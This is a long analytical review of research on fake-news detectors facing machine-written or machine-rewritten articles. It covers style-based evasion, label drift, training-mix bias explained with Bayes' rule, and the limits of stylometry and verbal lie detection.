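The direction of the result is clear, but its size is less certain. Mehdiyev trained each detector once and does not report whether the training set excluded the 906 originals. If it included them, the near-perfect starting scores partly reflect memorization, and rewording an article would lower the score simply because the detector had not seen the new wording. He also notes that detectors trained on articles from 2017 may be partly reacting to nine years of change in the news.

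ISOT probably makes detectors look better than they are. Mehdiyev removed the Reuters datelines that gave away its true articles, but other differences remain. A program that only weighs word frequencies scored 0.996, which is hard to believe if the task requires separating true claims from false ones. The false articles come from hyperpartisan publishers, so a detector could learn to recognize partisanship instead. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) summarizes an older experiment in which Potthast and colleagues found that style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream news fairly well (an F1 of 0.78) but false from true news poorly (0.46).

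Mehdiyev also counted an average of about one quotation mark for every four false originals, but several in each rewrite. The first figure is strangely low for political news, so either the collection lost most of its quotation marks or the counting software missed them. He doesn't give the figure for the true articles, so it is unclear whether the detectors could have used quotation marks as a cue, but this gap should be ruled out as a cause before anyone attributes the whole loss to style.

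The rewrites also reduced the more ordinary signs of partisan writing. All three models shortened the sentences by 26% to 32%, cut the density of exclamation marks by about half and used 35% to 50% fewer words expressing certainty, such as "definitely". Claude changed the style most overall and Gemini least, yet Gemini weakened two of the four detectors the most. Mehdiyev infers that the direction of a change in style matters more than its size. This fits the figures, but he did not test it by altering the features one at a time.

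### Whether the rewritten article is still false

A language model may soften or correct a false claim while rewriting it, so a detector that labels the new article true may be right. Similarly, a true article rewritten in tabloid style may pick up exaggerations that make it false. In both cases, an experiment that copies the original label onto the rewritten article counts the detector's correct answer as an error.

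The evidence from Wu and colleagues is indirect because they checked training articles rewritten in an objective tone, not the test articles rewritten in the style of CNN or the National Enquirer. They had GPT-3.5, which had also written the rewrites, summarize the central claim of one version and judge whether the other version supported it. Between 86% and 89% of the pairs passed, depending on the dataset and the direction of the comparison, so more than one in ten failed a fairly lenient test. In the paper's example, the original states flatly that photos showed someone smoking marijuana, but the rewrite weakens this to "allegedly smoking marijuana".

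Das and Dodge relied on BERTScore to compare paraphrases with the original texts. The measure turns each word into a vector that reflects its context, matches it to the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. Das and Dodge found that some paraphrases with high scores had changed the sentiment. On the COVID-19 items, Pegasus's paraphrases hurt detection most and also had much lower similarity scores than GPT's. Some of the additional errors may therefore come from changed content.

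Tahmasebi and colleagues had a misinformation expert compare 30 rewritten PolitiFact articles with their originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept the facts. The negative versions did worst, with three of ten changing something, mostly by altering quotations. The neutral result lends some support to the finding that a neutral tone helps false articles get past detectors, but ten articles are very few. Even if one neutral rewrite in five changed a fact, a sample of ten would show no changes about 11% of the time. The negative result casts some doubt on the finding that a negative tone gets true articles flagged, because some of those articles may no longer have been true.

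Mehdiyev used three language models as judges and accepted a rewrite if at least two of them found that the false claim had survived. The judges accepted 99.0% to 99.8% of the rewrites they judged and rejected only 13 in total. Those rejections account for at most 13 of the 94 articles excluded from the set of 906. Most of the others lacked a Gemini version to judge, which Mehdiyev attributes to refusals on strongly partisan material.

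But two of the three judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had also written rewrites, and no person checked the verdicts. Mehdiyev is wrong to treat the 1% to 2% rejection rate as an upper limit on the judges' mistakes, because a judge that accepted every rewrite would have a rejection rate of zero however many mistakes it made. Tahmasebi and colleagues compared the verdicts of a much smaller model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on whether facts were preserved with those of their expert. Agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Better models may do better, but a human check of even 50 of Mehdiyev's rewrites would have been more useful than a third judge.

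Language models sometimes correct a false statement they were told to include. For *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang and colleagues had two researchers review 480 machine-written articles that were supposed to be false. The model had corrected the false statement in 17 of them, and the reviewers could not establish whether another 18 were true or false. Together these make up about 7% of the sample. Writing a false article from instructions is a different task from rewriting an existing one, so the rate may not apply to rewrites. Errors at that rate could not produce a loss as large as DeBERTa's on Claude's rewrites, but they could easily produce the smaller losses that Das and Dodge found.

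### Whether machine-written falsehood resembles authentic news

Some researchers go further and argue that machine-written false articles resemble authentic news more closely than human-written ones do. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion using health news in *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News*. Their method, VLPrompt, has a language model turn a true article into a false one of similar style and length. Their dataset contained 1,360 authentic articles from medical websites, 469 human-written false articles from fact-checking sites' archives, and 1,345 machine-written false articles, some made with VLPrompt and some with simpler methods.

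A language model and two human evaluators checked whether the new articles differed in substance from their sources. The human evaluators agreed that all 80 of the accepted articles they looked at did. This shows that the articles changed, but a changed article is not always false. One new article clearly reversed its source's claim that drinking more water can reduce the risk of heart failure, reporting instead that it can increase the risk.

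The claim about resemblance comes from comparing two experiments. When the data included the human-written false articles, BERT reached 78.1% accuracy, RoBERTa 76.4% and a fine-tuned Llama2-7b 83.6%. Without them, accuracy rose to 86.5%, 90.1% and 97.1% respectively. Sun and colleagues infer that the machine-written articles lie nearer to authentic news in the detectors' internal representation, though they did not measure those distances. In their view, this is why adding human-written falsehoods to the training data leads detectors to confuse machine-written articles with authentic news.

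The comparison is flawed because the test set changed along with the training set. The accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, which wasn't trained on either version, also rose, from 59.2% to 76.9%. Its published precision and recall imply that about 57% of the articles in the first test set were false, but only a third in the second. A program that labeled everything true would therefore have improved from 43% to 67%. ChatGPT-3.5's results still give the idea some support. It found 41.1% of the false articles when some were human-written and 36.4% when all were machine-written, which suggests that the machine-written ones were somewhat harder for it to detect.

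The results on GossipCop++ look like the reverse, with detectors catching nearly all the machine-written false articles but far fewer of the human-written ones. The language model's source material may partly explain the difference. VLPrompt starts with an authentic article and keeps its subject, length and professional tone, while the human-written false articles in the same dataset come from elsewhere. The false articles that ChatGPT wrote for GossipCop++ were based on false stories, so they kept nothing from the true ones.

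After training, Llama2-7b reached 97.1% accuracy when it had to separate only machine-written false articles from authentic ones. It may have done so by recognizing machine authorship, since people wrote all the authentic articles. Like the detectors trained on GossipCop++, it was given no accurate articles written by machines.

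## The view that the training mix decides which error a detector makes

Some detectors flag accurate machine-written articles as false, and others miss machine-written falsehoods. Both errors may result from how machine-written text is divided between the true and false examples in the training data. On this view, a detector learns to treat machine writing as a sign of falsehood if machine text is more common among its false training examples than among its true ones, and as a sign of truth if it is more common among the true ones. The main evidence is the follow-up study by Su, Cardie and Nakov, who trained detectors on 15 different mixes of human-written and machine-written news.

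### Fifteen training mixes

Su, Cardie and Nakov trained each detector on about 2,450 true and 2,450 false articles from GossipCop++, 60% of the 4,084 they had of each. They varied the machine-written share of the true and false articles separately. The true articles were all human-written, half machine-written or all machine-written, settings they named "Human Legacy", "Transitional Coexistence" and "Machine Dominance". The names refer to a past, a present and a possible future of news writing, though they warn against reading the settings as predictions. The machine-written share of the false articles was 0%, 33%, 50%, 67% or 100%.

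They trained the 2023 study's ten pretrained models on every mix, which produced 150 detectors, and tested each one on all four classes. The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy on each class of GossipCop++, in percent.

| Machine share of true training articles | Machine share of false training articles | Human-written true | Machine-written true | Human-written false | Machine-written false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
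| 0% | 0% | 83.7 | 79.9 | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| 0% | 33% | 77.3 | 21.5 | 80.4 | 99.6 |
| 0% | 50% | 80.7 | 19.5 | 75.4 | 99.8 |
| 0% | 67% | 83.5 | 18.1 | 68.8 | 99.8 |
| 0% | 100% | 97.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 99.8 |
| 50% | 0% | 75.9 | 97.2 | 79.9 | 20.4 |
| 50% | 33% | 67.5 | 91.6 | 84.9 | 98.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 66.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 99.3 |
| 50% | 67% | 72.1 | 84.5 | 77.4 | 99.5 |
| 50% | 100% | 95.2 | 79.7 | 26.2 | 99.6 |
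| 100% | 0% | 29.0 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 33% | 18.1 | 89.4 | 95.5 | 98.0 |
| 100% | 50% | 23.3 | 89.6 | 94.0 | 99.1 |
| 100% | 67% | 24.5 | 87.4 | 93.3 | 99.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 85.4 | 85.7 | 43.7 | 99.5 |

RoBERTa-large did about equally well on all four classes even though it was trained only on human-written articles (the top row). When ChatGPT's fabrications replaced a third of the false training articles, the model's accuracy on machine-written true articles fell from 79.9% to 21.5%, which is the same bias against machine text as in the 2023 study.

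When Su, Cardie and Nakov put the machine text in the true half of the training data, the detector made the opposite error and learned to treat machine writing as a sign of truth. Trained with half of the true articles and none of the false ones machine-written, RoBERTa-large correctly classified 97.2% of the machine-written true articles but only 20.4% of the machine-written false ones.

Two of the rows show that the total amount of machine text doesn't determine which error a detector makes. In both, a quarter of the training articles are machine-written, but these make up half of the false articles in one row and half of the true articles in the other. The first mix produced a detector that wrongly flags about four in five accurate machine-written articles, while the second produced one that passes about four in five false ones.

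The other nine models behaved similarly. Averaged over all ten, accuracy on machine-written true articles fell from 84.3% after human-only training to 40.3% when a third of the false training examples were machine-written. Accuracy on machine-written false articles fell from 75.0% after human-only training to 19.9% when only the true half of the training data contained machine text. The size of the error also depended on the model. With a third of the false examples machine-written, accuracy on machine-written true articles ranged from 21.5% for RoBERTa-large to 54.6% for BERT-large. Su, Cardie and Nakov give a single figure for each detector, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the large reversals occur in all ten models.

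### Deriving the pattern

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, accounts for much of this. Suppose a detector takes two things from an article, its content c and its style s, and that the two are independent given the label. In other words, among false articles the content gives no hint of the style, and the same holds among true ones. Then

log [P(false | c, s) / P(true | c, s)] = log [P(false) / P(true)] + log [P(c | false) / P(c | true)] + log [P(s | false) / P(s | true)].

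The left side is the log-odds that the article is false. It is positive when "false" is the more probable label and negative when "true" is. The first term on the right is the prior, which depends only on the fraction of training articles that are false. It is zero here because half of them are false. The second term is the evidence from content, and the third is the evidence from style. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), a theoretical paper about classifiers in general, proves an equivalent result under the same assumption of independence.

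The third term depends on the training mix. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a single style cue that appears in 95% of machine-written articles and 5% of human-written ones, whether they are true or false. If a is the machine-written share of the false training articles and b is the machine-written share of the true ones, the cue appears in 0.05 + 0.9a of the false articles and 0.05 + 0.9b of the true ones. For an article that has the cue, the style ratio is therefore

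P(cue | false) / P(cue | true) = (0.05 + 0.9a) / (0.05 + 0.9b).

If half of the false articles and none of the true ones are machine-written, the ratio is 0.50/0.05 = 10. If half of the true articles and none of the false ones are machine-written, it is 1/10. If the machine-written share is the same for both, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the cue has no effect on the label.

A ratio of 10 is enough to outweigh fairly good evidence from content. If an accurate article's content favors "true" by 4 to 1, the odds of "false" are 0.25. The machine cue raises those odds to 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, a probability of 71%, so the detector flags the article. If a false article's content favors "false" by 4 to 1, a ratio of 1/10 lowers the odds of "false" from 4 to 0.4, a probability of 29%, so the detector doesn't flag it.

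The absence of the cue is also evidence, and the ratio for an article without it is (0.95 − 0.9a) / (0.95 − 0.9b). The next table lists the two illustrative ratios alongside RoBERTa-large's actual accuracy when all the true training articles are human-written.

| Machine share of false training articles | Ratio if cue present | Ratio if cue absent | Accuracy on machine-written true (%) | Accuracy on human-written false (%) |
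|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 79.9 | 77.9 |
| 33% | 7 | 0.68 | 21.5 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.53 | 19.5 | 75.4 |
| 67% | 13 | 0.37 | 18.1 | 68.8 |
| 100% | 19 | 0.05 | 19.8 | 12.1 |

The ratio for articles with the cue rises from 1 to 7 at the first step, its largest proportional increase, and less than triples after that. Accuracy on machine-written true articles also falls sharply at the first step, then barely changes. For articles without the cue, the ratio falls slowly until the end, then drops sharply when the detector has no human-written false articles to learn from. Accuracy on human-written false articles drops sharply at the same point. Su, Cardie and Nakov attribute both drops in accuracy to shortcuts, and suggest that in the last case the detector mainly checks whether a machine wrote the article.

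The formula does not explain all of the results. According to it, a larger machine-written share of the false examples should make a detector more lenient with human-written text, so accuracy should rise on human-written true articles and fall on human-written false ones. Su, Cardie and Nakov describe their results this way. But in all three settings, RoBERTa-large's accuracy moved in the opposite direction on both classes when the share rose from 0% to 33%. With an all-human true half, for example, its accuracy on human-written true articles fell from 83.7% to 77.3% before recovering.

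### Where the formula fails

The formula fails more seriously when all the true training articles are machine-written. If a third of the false ones are too, the illustrative cue has a ratio of 0.35/0.95, or 0.37, which makes it moderate evidence that an article is true. RoBERTa-large still correctly classified 98.0% of the machine-written false articles and 89.4% of the machine-written true ones. Both groups are machine-written, so the detector must have used something other than authorship to separate them.

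No single content term makes the formula fit both results. If the content of machine-written articles made their label obvious, a style ratio of 0.37 would do little harm. But content should then also have helped RoBERTa-large recognize machine-written true articles when the true half of its training data was all human-written and a third of the false half was machine-written, and it got only 21.5% of them right. The detector seems to learn how to separate true machine text from false machine text only if its training data contains both, which means that the effects of content and style do not simply add up.

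When all the true training articles were machine-written and none of the false ones were, RoBERTa-large caught 4.4% of the machine-written false test articles. Including about 800 machine-written false articles in training was enough to raise that to 98.0%. Su, Cardie and Nakov suggest that it may be easier to tell whether an article is true when it is machine-written than when it is human-written. Another possibility, as in the 2023 study, is that the detector was separating paraphrases from fabrications. In the Urdu datasets, where the true and false machine-written texts were both paraphrases, Ali and colleagues found that their four-class models did worse on the machine-written classes than on the human-written ones.

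The same detector correctly labeled 95.5% of the human-written false articles but only 18.1% of the human-written true ones, because every human-written article in its training data was false. So it distinguished true from false among machine-written articles but relied largely on authorship for human-written ones. This difference isn't visible in its average accuracy over the four classes, which was about 75%.

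Theoretical work on neural networks may explain why a few hundred examples changed so much. *Complexity Matters* (2024) analyzes how networks learn when an easy but misleading feature accompanies a harder, relevant one. It cites experiments in which networks still learned the harder feature as long as the misleading one did not predict the label perfectly. Authorship predicts the label perfectly when all the true training articles are machine-written and all the false ones are human-written. A detector can then reach a very low training loss from authorship alone, so training does little to make it learn anything else. Once some false articles are machine-written too, the detector can no longer reach such a low loss from authorship alone.

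The formula also describes an ideal classifier, which gives style exactly the weight that the training data justifies. A real network may give it more. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a small two-layer network learning whether exactly one of two inputs is on, when a simpler feature also correlates with the answer. The simpler feature competes with the real signal during training and eventually suppresses it, and it inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. A two-layer network on an artificial problem is very different from RoBERTa on celebrity news, so the proof supports the possibility that a detector overweights style but can't be used to estimate by how much.

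Even an ideal classifier can fail badly when the mix changes. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports an experiment on artificial data with two features. The first matched the label 75% of the time in every dataset. The second matched it 95% and 70% of the time in the two training sets, but 10% of the time in the test set. A classifier trained in the ordinary way was 9.9% accurate on the test set, although using the first feature alone would have given 75%. The second feature was more accurate on average in training, so following it whenever the two disagreed gave better training accuracy. Nothing in the training data indicated that its relationship to the label would reverse in the test set.

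### A second test with other texts

The GossipCop++ results all come from one text generator and one source of celebrity news. Wan and colleagues produced a similar reversal with more varied material. They sorted existing articles by style, as in their perplexity test, and also had Llama 3 rewrite true and false texts from 16 datasets. For the tone test, Llama 3 wrote formal and informal versions. The researchers paired one tone with true texts and the other with false texts during training, then swapped the pairing for the test. As in the Urdu study, the true and false texts went through the same rewriting process.

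DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% under ordinary conditions to 6.7% in the tone test, and to 11.2% with general rewriting prompts that did not ask for a particular tone. Both figures are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the detector was consistently applying a pattern it had learned from the training pairs. The accuracy of Mistral and Llama 3, two language models that were not trained on those pairs, changed by only a few points, but it had started at just 53.9% and 58.8%.

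Two checks make it unlikely that the large losses came from some other damage done by the rewriting. When Wan and colleagues trained and tested on the rewritten texts without tying style to the label, accuracy changed only slightly. They also prompted Llama 3 to write as a young or an old person, or as a man or a woman. Expert readers could not tell these versions apart, and DeBERTa kept an accuracy of about 74% when the pairing of style and label was swapped. The large losses therefore required both a style difference that a detector could pick up and a training set in which that difference predicted the label.

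The experiment matched style to label in training and then reversed the match completely, which is more extreme than most real collections would be. Wan and colleagues also kept DeBERTa's weights fixed and trained only a small network on top of it, whereas Su, Cardie and Nakov fine-tuned their models. The experiment confirms the direction of the effect in many kinds of text, but its figures can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in a deployed detector.

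### Training advice and the test on political news

Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend human-only training for a detector that will be used on the same kind of news it was trained on, or when the amount of machine text it will receive is unknown, because this training makes accuracy more even across classes. After human-only training, RoBERTa-large's accuracy differed by 8 percentage points between its best and worst classes. After training on equal numbers of articles from all four classes, the gap was 33 points, with accuracy ranging from 66.6% on human-written true articles to 99.3% on machine-written false ones.

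RoBERTa-large is a favorable example because it was the most balanced of the ten models after human-only training. The least balanced, ALBERT-base, had a 30-point gap between its best and worst classes. The table below therefore averages all ten models, in percent, and adds results on the political news of PolitiFact++, which none of the detectors had trained on.

| Training articles | Test set | Human-written true | Machine-written true | Human-written false | Machine-written false |
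|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | GossipCop++ | 84.4 | 84.3 | 68.5 | 75.0 |
| Equal numbers from all four classes | GossipCop++ | 75.3 | 89.8 | 72.1 | 95.9 |
| Human-only | PolitiFact++ | 66.6 | 82.2 | 51.1 | 68.0 |
| Equal numbers from all four classes | PolitiFact++ | 56.1 | 88.5 | 60.6 | 96.7 |

On both test sets, the even mix lowered average accuracy on human-written true articles by 9 to 11 points and raised it on the other three classes. On GossipCop++, the even mix was more accurate than human-only training when all four classes counted equally (83.3% compared with 78.0%) but less accurate when only the two human-written classes counted (73.7% compared with 76.5%). The choice of training data therefore depends on which articles the detector will be used on and how much harm comes from flagging an accurate human-written article. The even mix contained only half as many human-written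 examples, which may explain the loss on human-written true articles, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the amount of human text from the effect of its share.

Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend adding some machine-written true and false articles to the training data when a detector will be used on an unfamiliar kind of news. They base this on the gap between a detector's accuracy on GossipCop++ and its accuracy on PolitiFact++, which was usually smaller after mixed training. But the gap can shrink because accuracy on GossipCop++ fell. After human-only training, RoBERTa-large got 83.7% of the human-written true articles right on GossipCop++ and 31.4% on PolitiFact++, a gap of 52 points. After training on the even mix, it got 66.6% and 22.2%, a gap of 44 points, but with lower accuracy on both test sets. Nine of the ten models lost accuracy on human-written true political articles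 when they trained on the even mix. The advice holds up better for the other three classes, in which average accuracy on PolitiFact++ rose.

The 31.4% accuracy means that RoBERTa-large wrongly flagged 133 of the 194 accurate political articles written by people. Its accuracy on ChatGPT's paraphrases of true political articles was 74.2%, so a bias against machine text cannot be the cause. Document length may have played a part. In PolitiFact++, unlike GossipCop++, the human-written true articles are roughly ten times as long as the false ones, and some are far longer than an ordinary news story. Models of this type usually process only the first few hundred words, so length would not have affected them directly, but very long documents may also open differently. ELECTRA-base classified 90.7% of the same articles correctly after human-only training, so the failure depends heavily on the model.

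Su, Cardie and Nakov also advise using a smaller proportion of machine-written articles in training than the detector will meet in use. They don't specify how to divide the machine text between true and false examples, but detectors can make opposite errors with the same overall proportion, as happened with the two mixes that were a quarter machine text. They tested only three proportions of machine text in the true half, and they call for finer steps, especially below 50%. A newsroom that has only recently started to use language models would fall in that range.

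### What remains of the claim about older detectors

In the 2023 paper, Su, Zhuo and colleagues attributed the bias to "many existing detectors", though they tested none that had trained only on human-written articles. Human-only training is much closer to how older detectors were trained, and the bias disappears on average in models trained that way. On GossipCop++, the ten models correctly labeled 84.4% of human-written true articles and 84.3% of machine-written true ones. Six of the ten did better on the machine-written ones, and no model's accuracy on the two groups differed by more than about 6 points. On PolitiFact++, the models did better on average on the machine-written true articles.

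Su, Cardie and Nakov still see an inherent bias in these detectors, because eight of the ten caught more machine-written falsehoods than human-written ones. But if the detectors generally tended to call machine text false, they should also have raised more false alarms on accurate machine text, and on average they did not. More likely, ChatGPT's fabrications, which it based on false stories, resembled the false articles in the training data in some way.

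The claim applies to an older detector later updated with only machine-written falsehoods. Replacing a third of the false articles with machine-written ones was enough to create the bias in all ten models, and adding such examples seems an obvious way to prepare a detector for machine-written propaganda.

The results for human-only training are also limited because all the machine-written test articles came from ChatGPT in 2023, and every test article was either fully human-written or the output of a language model. Su, Cardie and Nakov point out that real articles are more likely to be mixed, for example when a person writes a draft and a language model improves it. A detector might treat mixed articles differently.

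Human-only training can also lead to the opposite error, where a detector misses falsehoods, because a language model can change the styles the detector has learned to associate with them. Suppose a calm tone appears in 80% of the human-written true training articles and 40% of the false ones. Its style ratio is then 0.5, so a calm tone halves the odds that an article is false. If a propagandist has a language model rewrite every false article calmly, the detector will halve the odds for all of them instead of 40%. Mehdiyev's detectors, which had also trained only on human-written articles, missed more falsehoods after rewriting.

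## The view that style cannot show whether machine-written text is true

Changing the training mix shifts a detector's errors from one class of text to another, but it may never enable the detector to recognize machine-written falsehood. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, argue that style is no help with this task. Their argument starts from two claims:

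- People write differently when they are trying to deceive.
- A language model writes in the same style whether its user wants to inform or to deceive.

They conclude that style can show that a machine wrote a text, but not whether the text is true.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the claim about language models. In terms of Bayes' rule, that claim means that for any style s,

P(s | machine-written, false) = P(s | machine-written, true).

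The style ratio is then 1, so style is no evidence for either label among articles known to be machine-written. A detector trained on an unbalanced set can still learn a misleading ratio, but no training set can make style informative about whether these articles are true.

The claim that people write differently when they lie explains why researchers expected style to reveal falsehood. It also supports Schuster and colleagues' point that machine-written falsehoods may be harder to detect than human-written ones. If the claim is wrong, style cannot reveal falsehood in human-written text either.

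### Whether people write differently when they lie

In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) trace the idea that style can reveal falsehood to the Undeutsch hypothesis, a 1967 proposal from forensic psychology. It holds that memories of events a person has lived through differ in content and quality from imagined events. For example, a truthful witness might mention the smell of a room, while someone inventing the scene might not. The hypothesis doesn't automatically apply to false news, because news writers mostly report what other people told them, and a writer who sincerely repeats a false rumor isn't lying.

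Early studies found differences in style between true and false news. Horne and Adalı (2017), in *This Just In*, compared 75 political stories from trusted outlets, such as the BBC, with 75 from sites known for false news, such as Infowars. The false stories were shorter, with simpler words and fewer quotations, and their headlines were longer and used more capitals. A classifier using four features reached 71% accuracy on the body text and 78% on the headlines, where guessing would give 50%. Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Detection of Fake News*, built two datasets covering seven kinds of news, compared the language of the fake and legitimate items, and trained detectors on them. Rashkin and colleagues concluded from their own comparison that stylistic cues can help determine whether a text is truthful.

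Horne and Adalı took their true and false stories from different outlets, as did Rashkin and colleagues, so their results may reflect the outlets' house styles. The study by Potthast and colleagues largely avoids this problem. BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked each of its 1,627 articles, which came from nine publishers. Potthast and colleagues dropped the three mainstream publishers, which had printed almost nothing false, and tried to separate true from false articles within the six hyperpartisan ones. They tested the classifier on publishers it had not been trained on.

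Style features gave 55% accuracy, worse than the 61% from calling every article true. Their F1 on false articles was 0.46, also worse than the 0.56 from calling every article false. The task was unusually hard in one respect, because about 70% of the articles in the false class mixed true and false statements. Even so, the results suggest that much of what the earlier classifiers had learned was the style of particular outlets.

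Reviews of lie-detection research give only weak support to the claim about people. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a 2022 review, describes a meta-analysis of five word-level cues. Self-references, negative emotion words and variety of vocabulary had each been examined at least 22 times, and none was related to lying. Generalizing terms such as "always" were related to lying, but the evidence came from only four studies. Exclusive words such as "except" were also related to lying, but the direction is unclear. The review reports that liars used more of both generalizing terms and exclusive words, yet gives the two effects opposite signs, so one of the directions is probably a mistake.

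*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, also from 2022, is more pessimistic. It cites simulations showing that if journals slightly favored positive results, the published evidence would look as it does even if no verbal or nonverbal cue helped people spot a lie. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* (2021) objects that such reanalyses rely on old studies, nearly all from 1970 to 1997, that dealt mainly with nonverbal behavior and emotions. It defends cues in the content of what people say, but researchers have studied those mostly in accounts of personal events.

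Programs that combine many cues detect deception better than any single cue does. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%, compared with about 55% for single word-count cues. Fake reviews were the most common material, and only 12% of the research reports used statements whose truth the researchers could verify. Accuracy was about 5 percentage points lower when the test and training texts came from different datasets, after adjustment for other differences between studies.

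Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspect that quirks of the datasets explain much of the earlier success in detecting deception from text. They had people write arguments for various statements and report whether they believed each statement. A text counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, even if the statement was true. No linguistic cue correlated significantly with deception, and the classifiers performed close to chance. Some cues did correlate with deception in four older datasets, but not consistently. For example, a score for "authentic" language correlated with honesty in opinion pieces but with lying in personal narratives.

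At most, liars have a weak tendency to write differently in some kinds of text, and there is little evidence of this in news when similar outlets are compared. This undermines the contrast Schuster and colleagues draw between human and machine falsehoods, but not their conclusion about machine-written text.

### True and false answers from the same generator

Schuster and colleagues built two tests in which knowing whether a human or a machine wrote a text would not reveal whether it was true. As their detector, they used the largest version of the Grover classifier, fine-tuned on examples from each test.

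For the extension test, the researchers took CNN articles from a collection that pairs each article with questions. They added a question to the end of each article and had Grover's generator write an answer. One article described a dispute over grain taxes between Argentine farmers and the country's president, Cristina Fernández. The question was who had appealed for dialogue and respect, and Grover's answer wrongly named one of her opponents. The researchers discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labeled the rest by hand as true or false. Finally, they removed from each article the sentence that contained the answer. The true answers represented the work of a responsible user who keeps only a program's accurate suggestions, and the false ones that of a malicious user who keeps only the inaccurate suggestions.

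The detector labeled 71% of the answers correctly, compared with 51% from always choosing the more common label. Length accounts for part of the difference. An answer counted as false if it contained even one false statement, so longer answers had more chances to be wrong. A program that used only length labeled 56% correctly. The detector correctly labeled 62% of the false answers that had ten words or fewer.

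Style may not explain the rest of the detector's success either. The detector received the article along with the answer, and Grover had trained on a large collection of news, so the detector could have recognized answers that conflicted with the article. The 71% is therefore a generous estimate of what this detector could do with style alone.

The modification test used articles from The New York Times. A program deleted some instances of "not" or "no" at random and inserted the same number in other places where the language model GPT-2 rated a negation as probable. Because the total stayed the same, counting negations would not help the detector. In a report on a Senate hearing, Tim Kaine's reply "It's federal law" became "It's not federal law". The detector scored 53% when an article had two such changes, and 65% when it had six or ten.

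This test shows that a tiny edit can reverse a claim with almost no change in style. It is weak evidence about how language models write, because people wrote nearly every word of the altered articles. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Schuster and colleagues found that the added negation changed the meaning of only 60% of the altered articles that human readers had taken for real, although each article had also lost a negation elsewhere.

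### How much easier it is to detect the author

Schuster and colleagues also trained the detector to tell machine-written text from human-written text, to check that it wasn't simply weak. The table shows its accuracy on both kinds of task.

| What the detector had to separate | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| True and false answers, all by Grover | 71 |
| Original and altered articles, two changes | 53 |
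| Original and altered articles, ten changes | 65 |
| Human-written answers and Grover's answers | 83 |
| Human-written articles and articles by GPT-2 | 94 |
| Human-written articles and articles extended by GPT-2, about 20% machine text | 95 |
| Human-written articles and articles extended by GPT-2, about 1% machine text | 95 |

The detector could find a single machine-written sentence in a long human-written article, so the small amount of altered text can't by itself explain its failures to tell true text from false. But comparing the 95% and 53% results exaggerates the difference, because the texts and the kinds of change were not the same. In the two tests with answers, which are the most closely matched, accuracy rose from 71% to 83% when people wrote the true answers, which gave the detector authorship as an additional cue.

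The detector also needed training examples from the same kind of attack to score well on authorship. Without them, it scored 90% on articles written entirely by GPT-2, but only 37% on articles with about 1% machine text.

Schuster and colleagues gave about 100 of the extension examples to two volunteers. The volunteer who had only the text reached an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other, who could consult outside sources, reached 0.84. The researchers see this as a reason to develop methods that check facts, although the data for training such methods can also have wording biases. Because each condition had only one person, the gap could partly reflect a difference in skill or effort. Outside sources plausibly helped in this test, though, because the researchers had removed the sentence with the answer from each article.

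### A generator that nobody told to lie

Grover's false answers were mistakes. The same question format produced both the true and the false answers, and the imagined users sorted them afterwards, so there was little reason for their style to differ. The result applies well to a propagandist who simply keeps a program's errors. It probably also applies to one who gives a model a false claim and asks for an ordinary news report, since the model may be unable to detect that the claim is false.

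The case is different when a user instructs a model to make up a story, because the request could change how the model writes as well as what it claims. Grover and GPT-2 were poorly suited to testing this because they were built to continue text, not to follow instructions as current models do.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, report a trace of this kind. Their method gives an article to a language model, LLaMA2-7B, with an instruction to rewrite it as fake news. The program doesn't use the rewrite. It records the probability p(wᵢ) that the model assigns to each of the N tokens already in the article, and averages them as

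−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ).

A low value means that the article's wording is predictable to a model primed to write fake news. Machine-written false articles tended to have lower values than machine-written true ones. Across 4,084 pairs of similar-length articles from GossipCop++, the difference was statistically significant for 55% of pairs, and for 72% when the method used only the sentences that most affected a BERT classifier's verdict.

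A detector built on these probabilities reached 93.7% accuracy on the machine-written articles in GossipCop++, far above the 71% in the extension test. But an ordinary RoBERTa detector reached 89.7% on the same articles without the special prompt. If true and false machine text had the same style, RoBERTa's accuracy should have been low as well, unless it was using content.

A simpler explanation than a style of falsehood is that the true articles in GossipCop++ are paraphrases and the false ones are invented. A paraphrase has to keep its source's names, figures and quotations, which are hard for a language model to predict, while an invented story can use the most probable details. Invented articles would therefore tend to have more predictable wording even if they happened to be true.

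Wang and colleagues repeated the test with articles from three other generators and got accuracies of 92% to 95%, so the trace is not unique to ChatGPT. But they produced those articles by the same procedure, so the difference between paraphrasing and inventing remained. Their other main test set mixes human-written and machine-written news, so authorship could have helped the detector classify the articles.

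A trace of invention could still help detect stories that propagandists have a model make up from scratch. The trace would probably be much weaker if they had the model paraphrase an existing false article, and it might cause false alarms on an honest article that a model drafted from a short summary. Testing whether falsehood itself leaves a trace would require true and false articles that a model wrote from equally detailed material with the same instructions.

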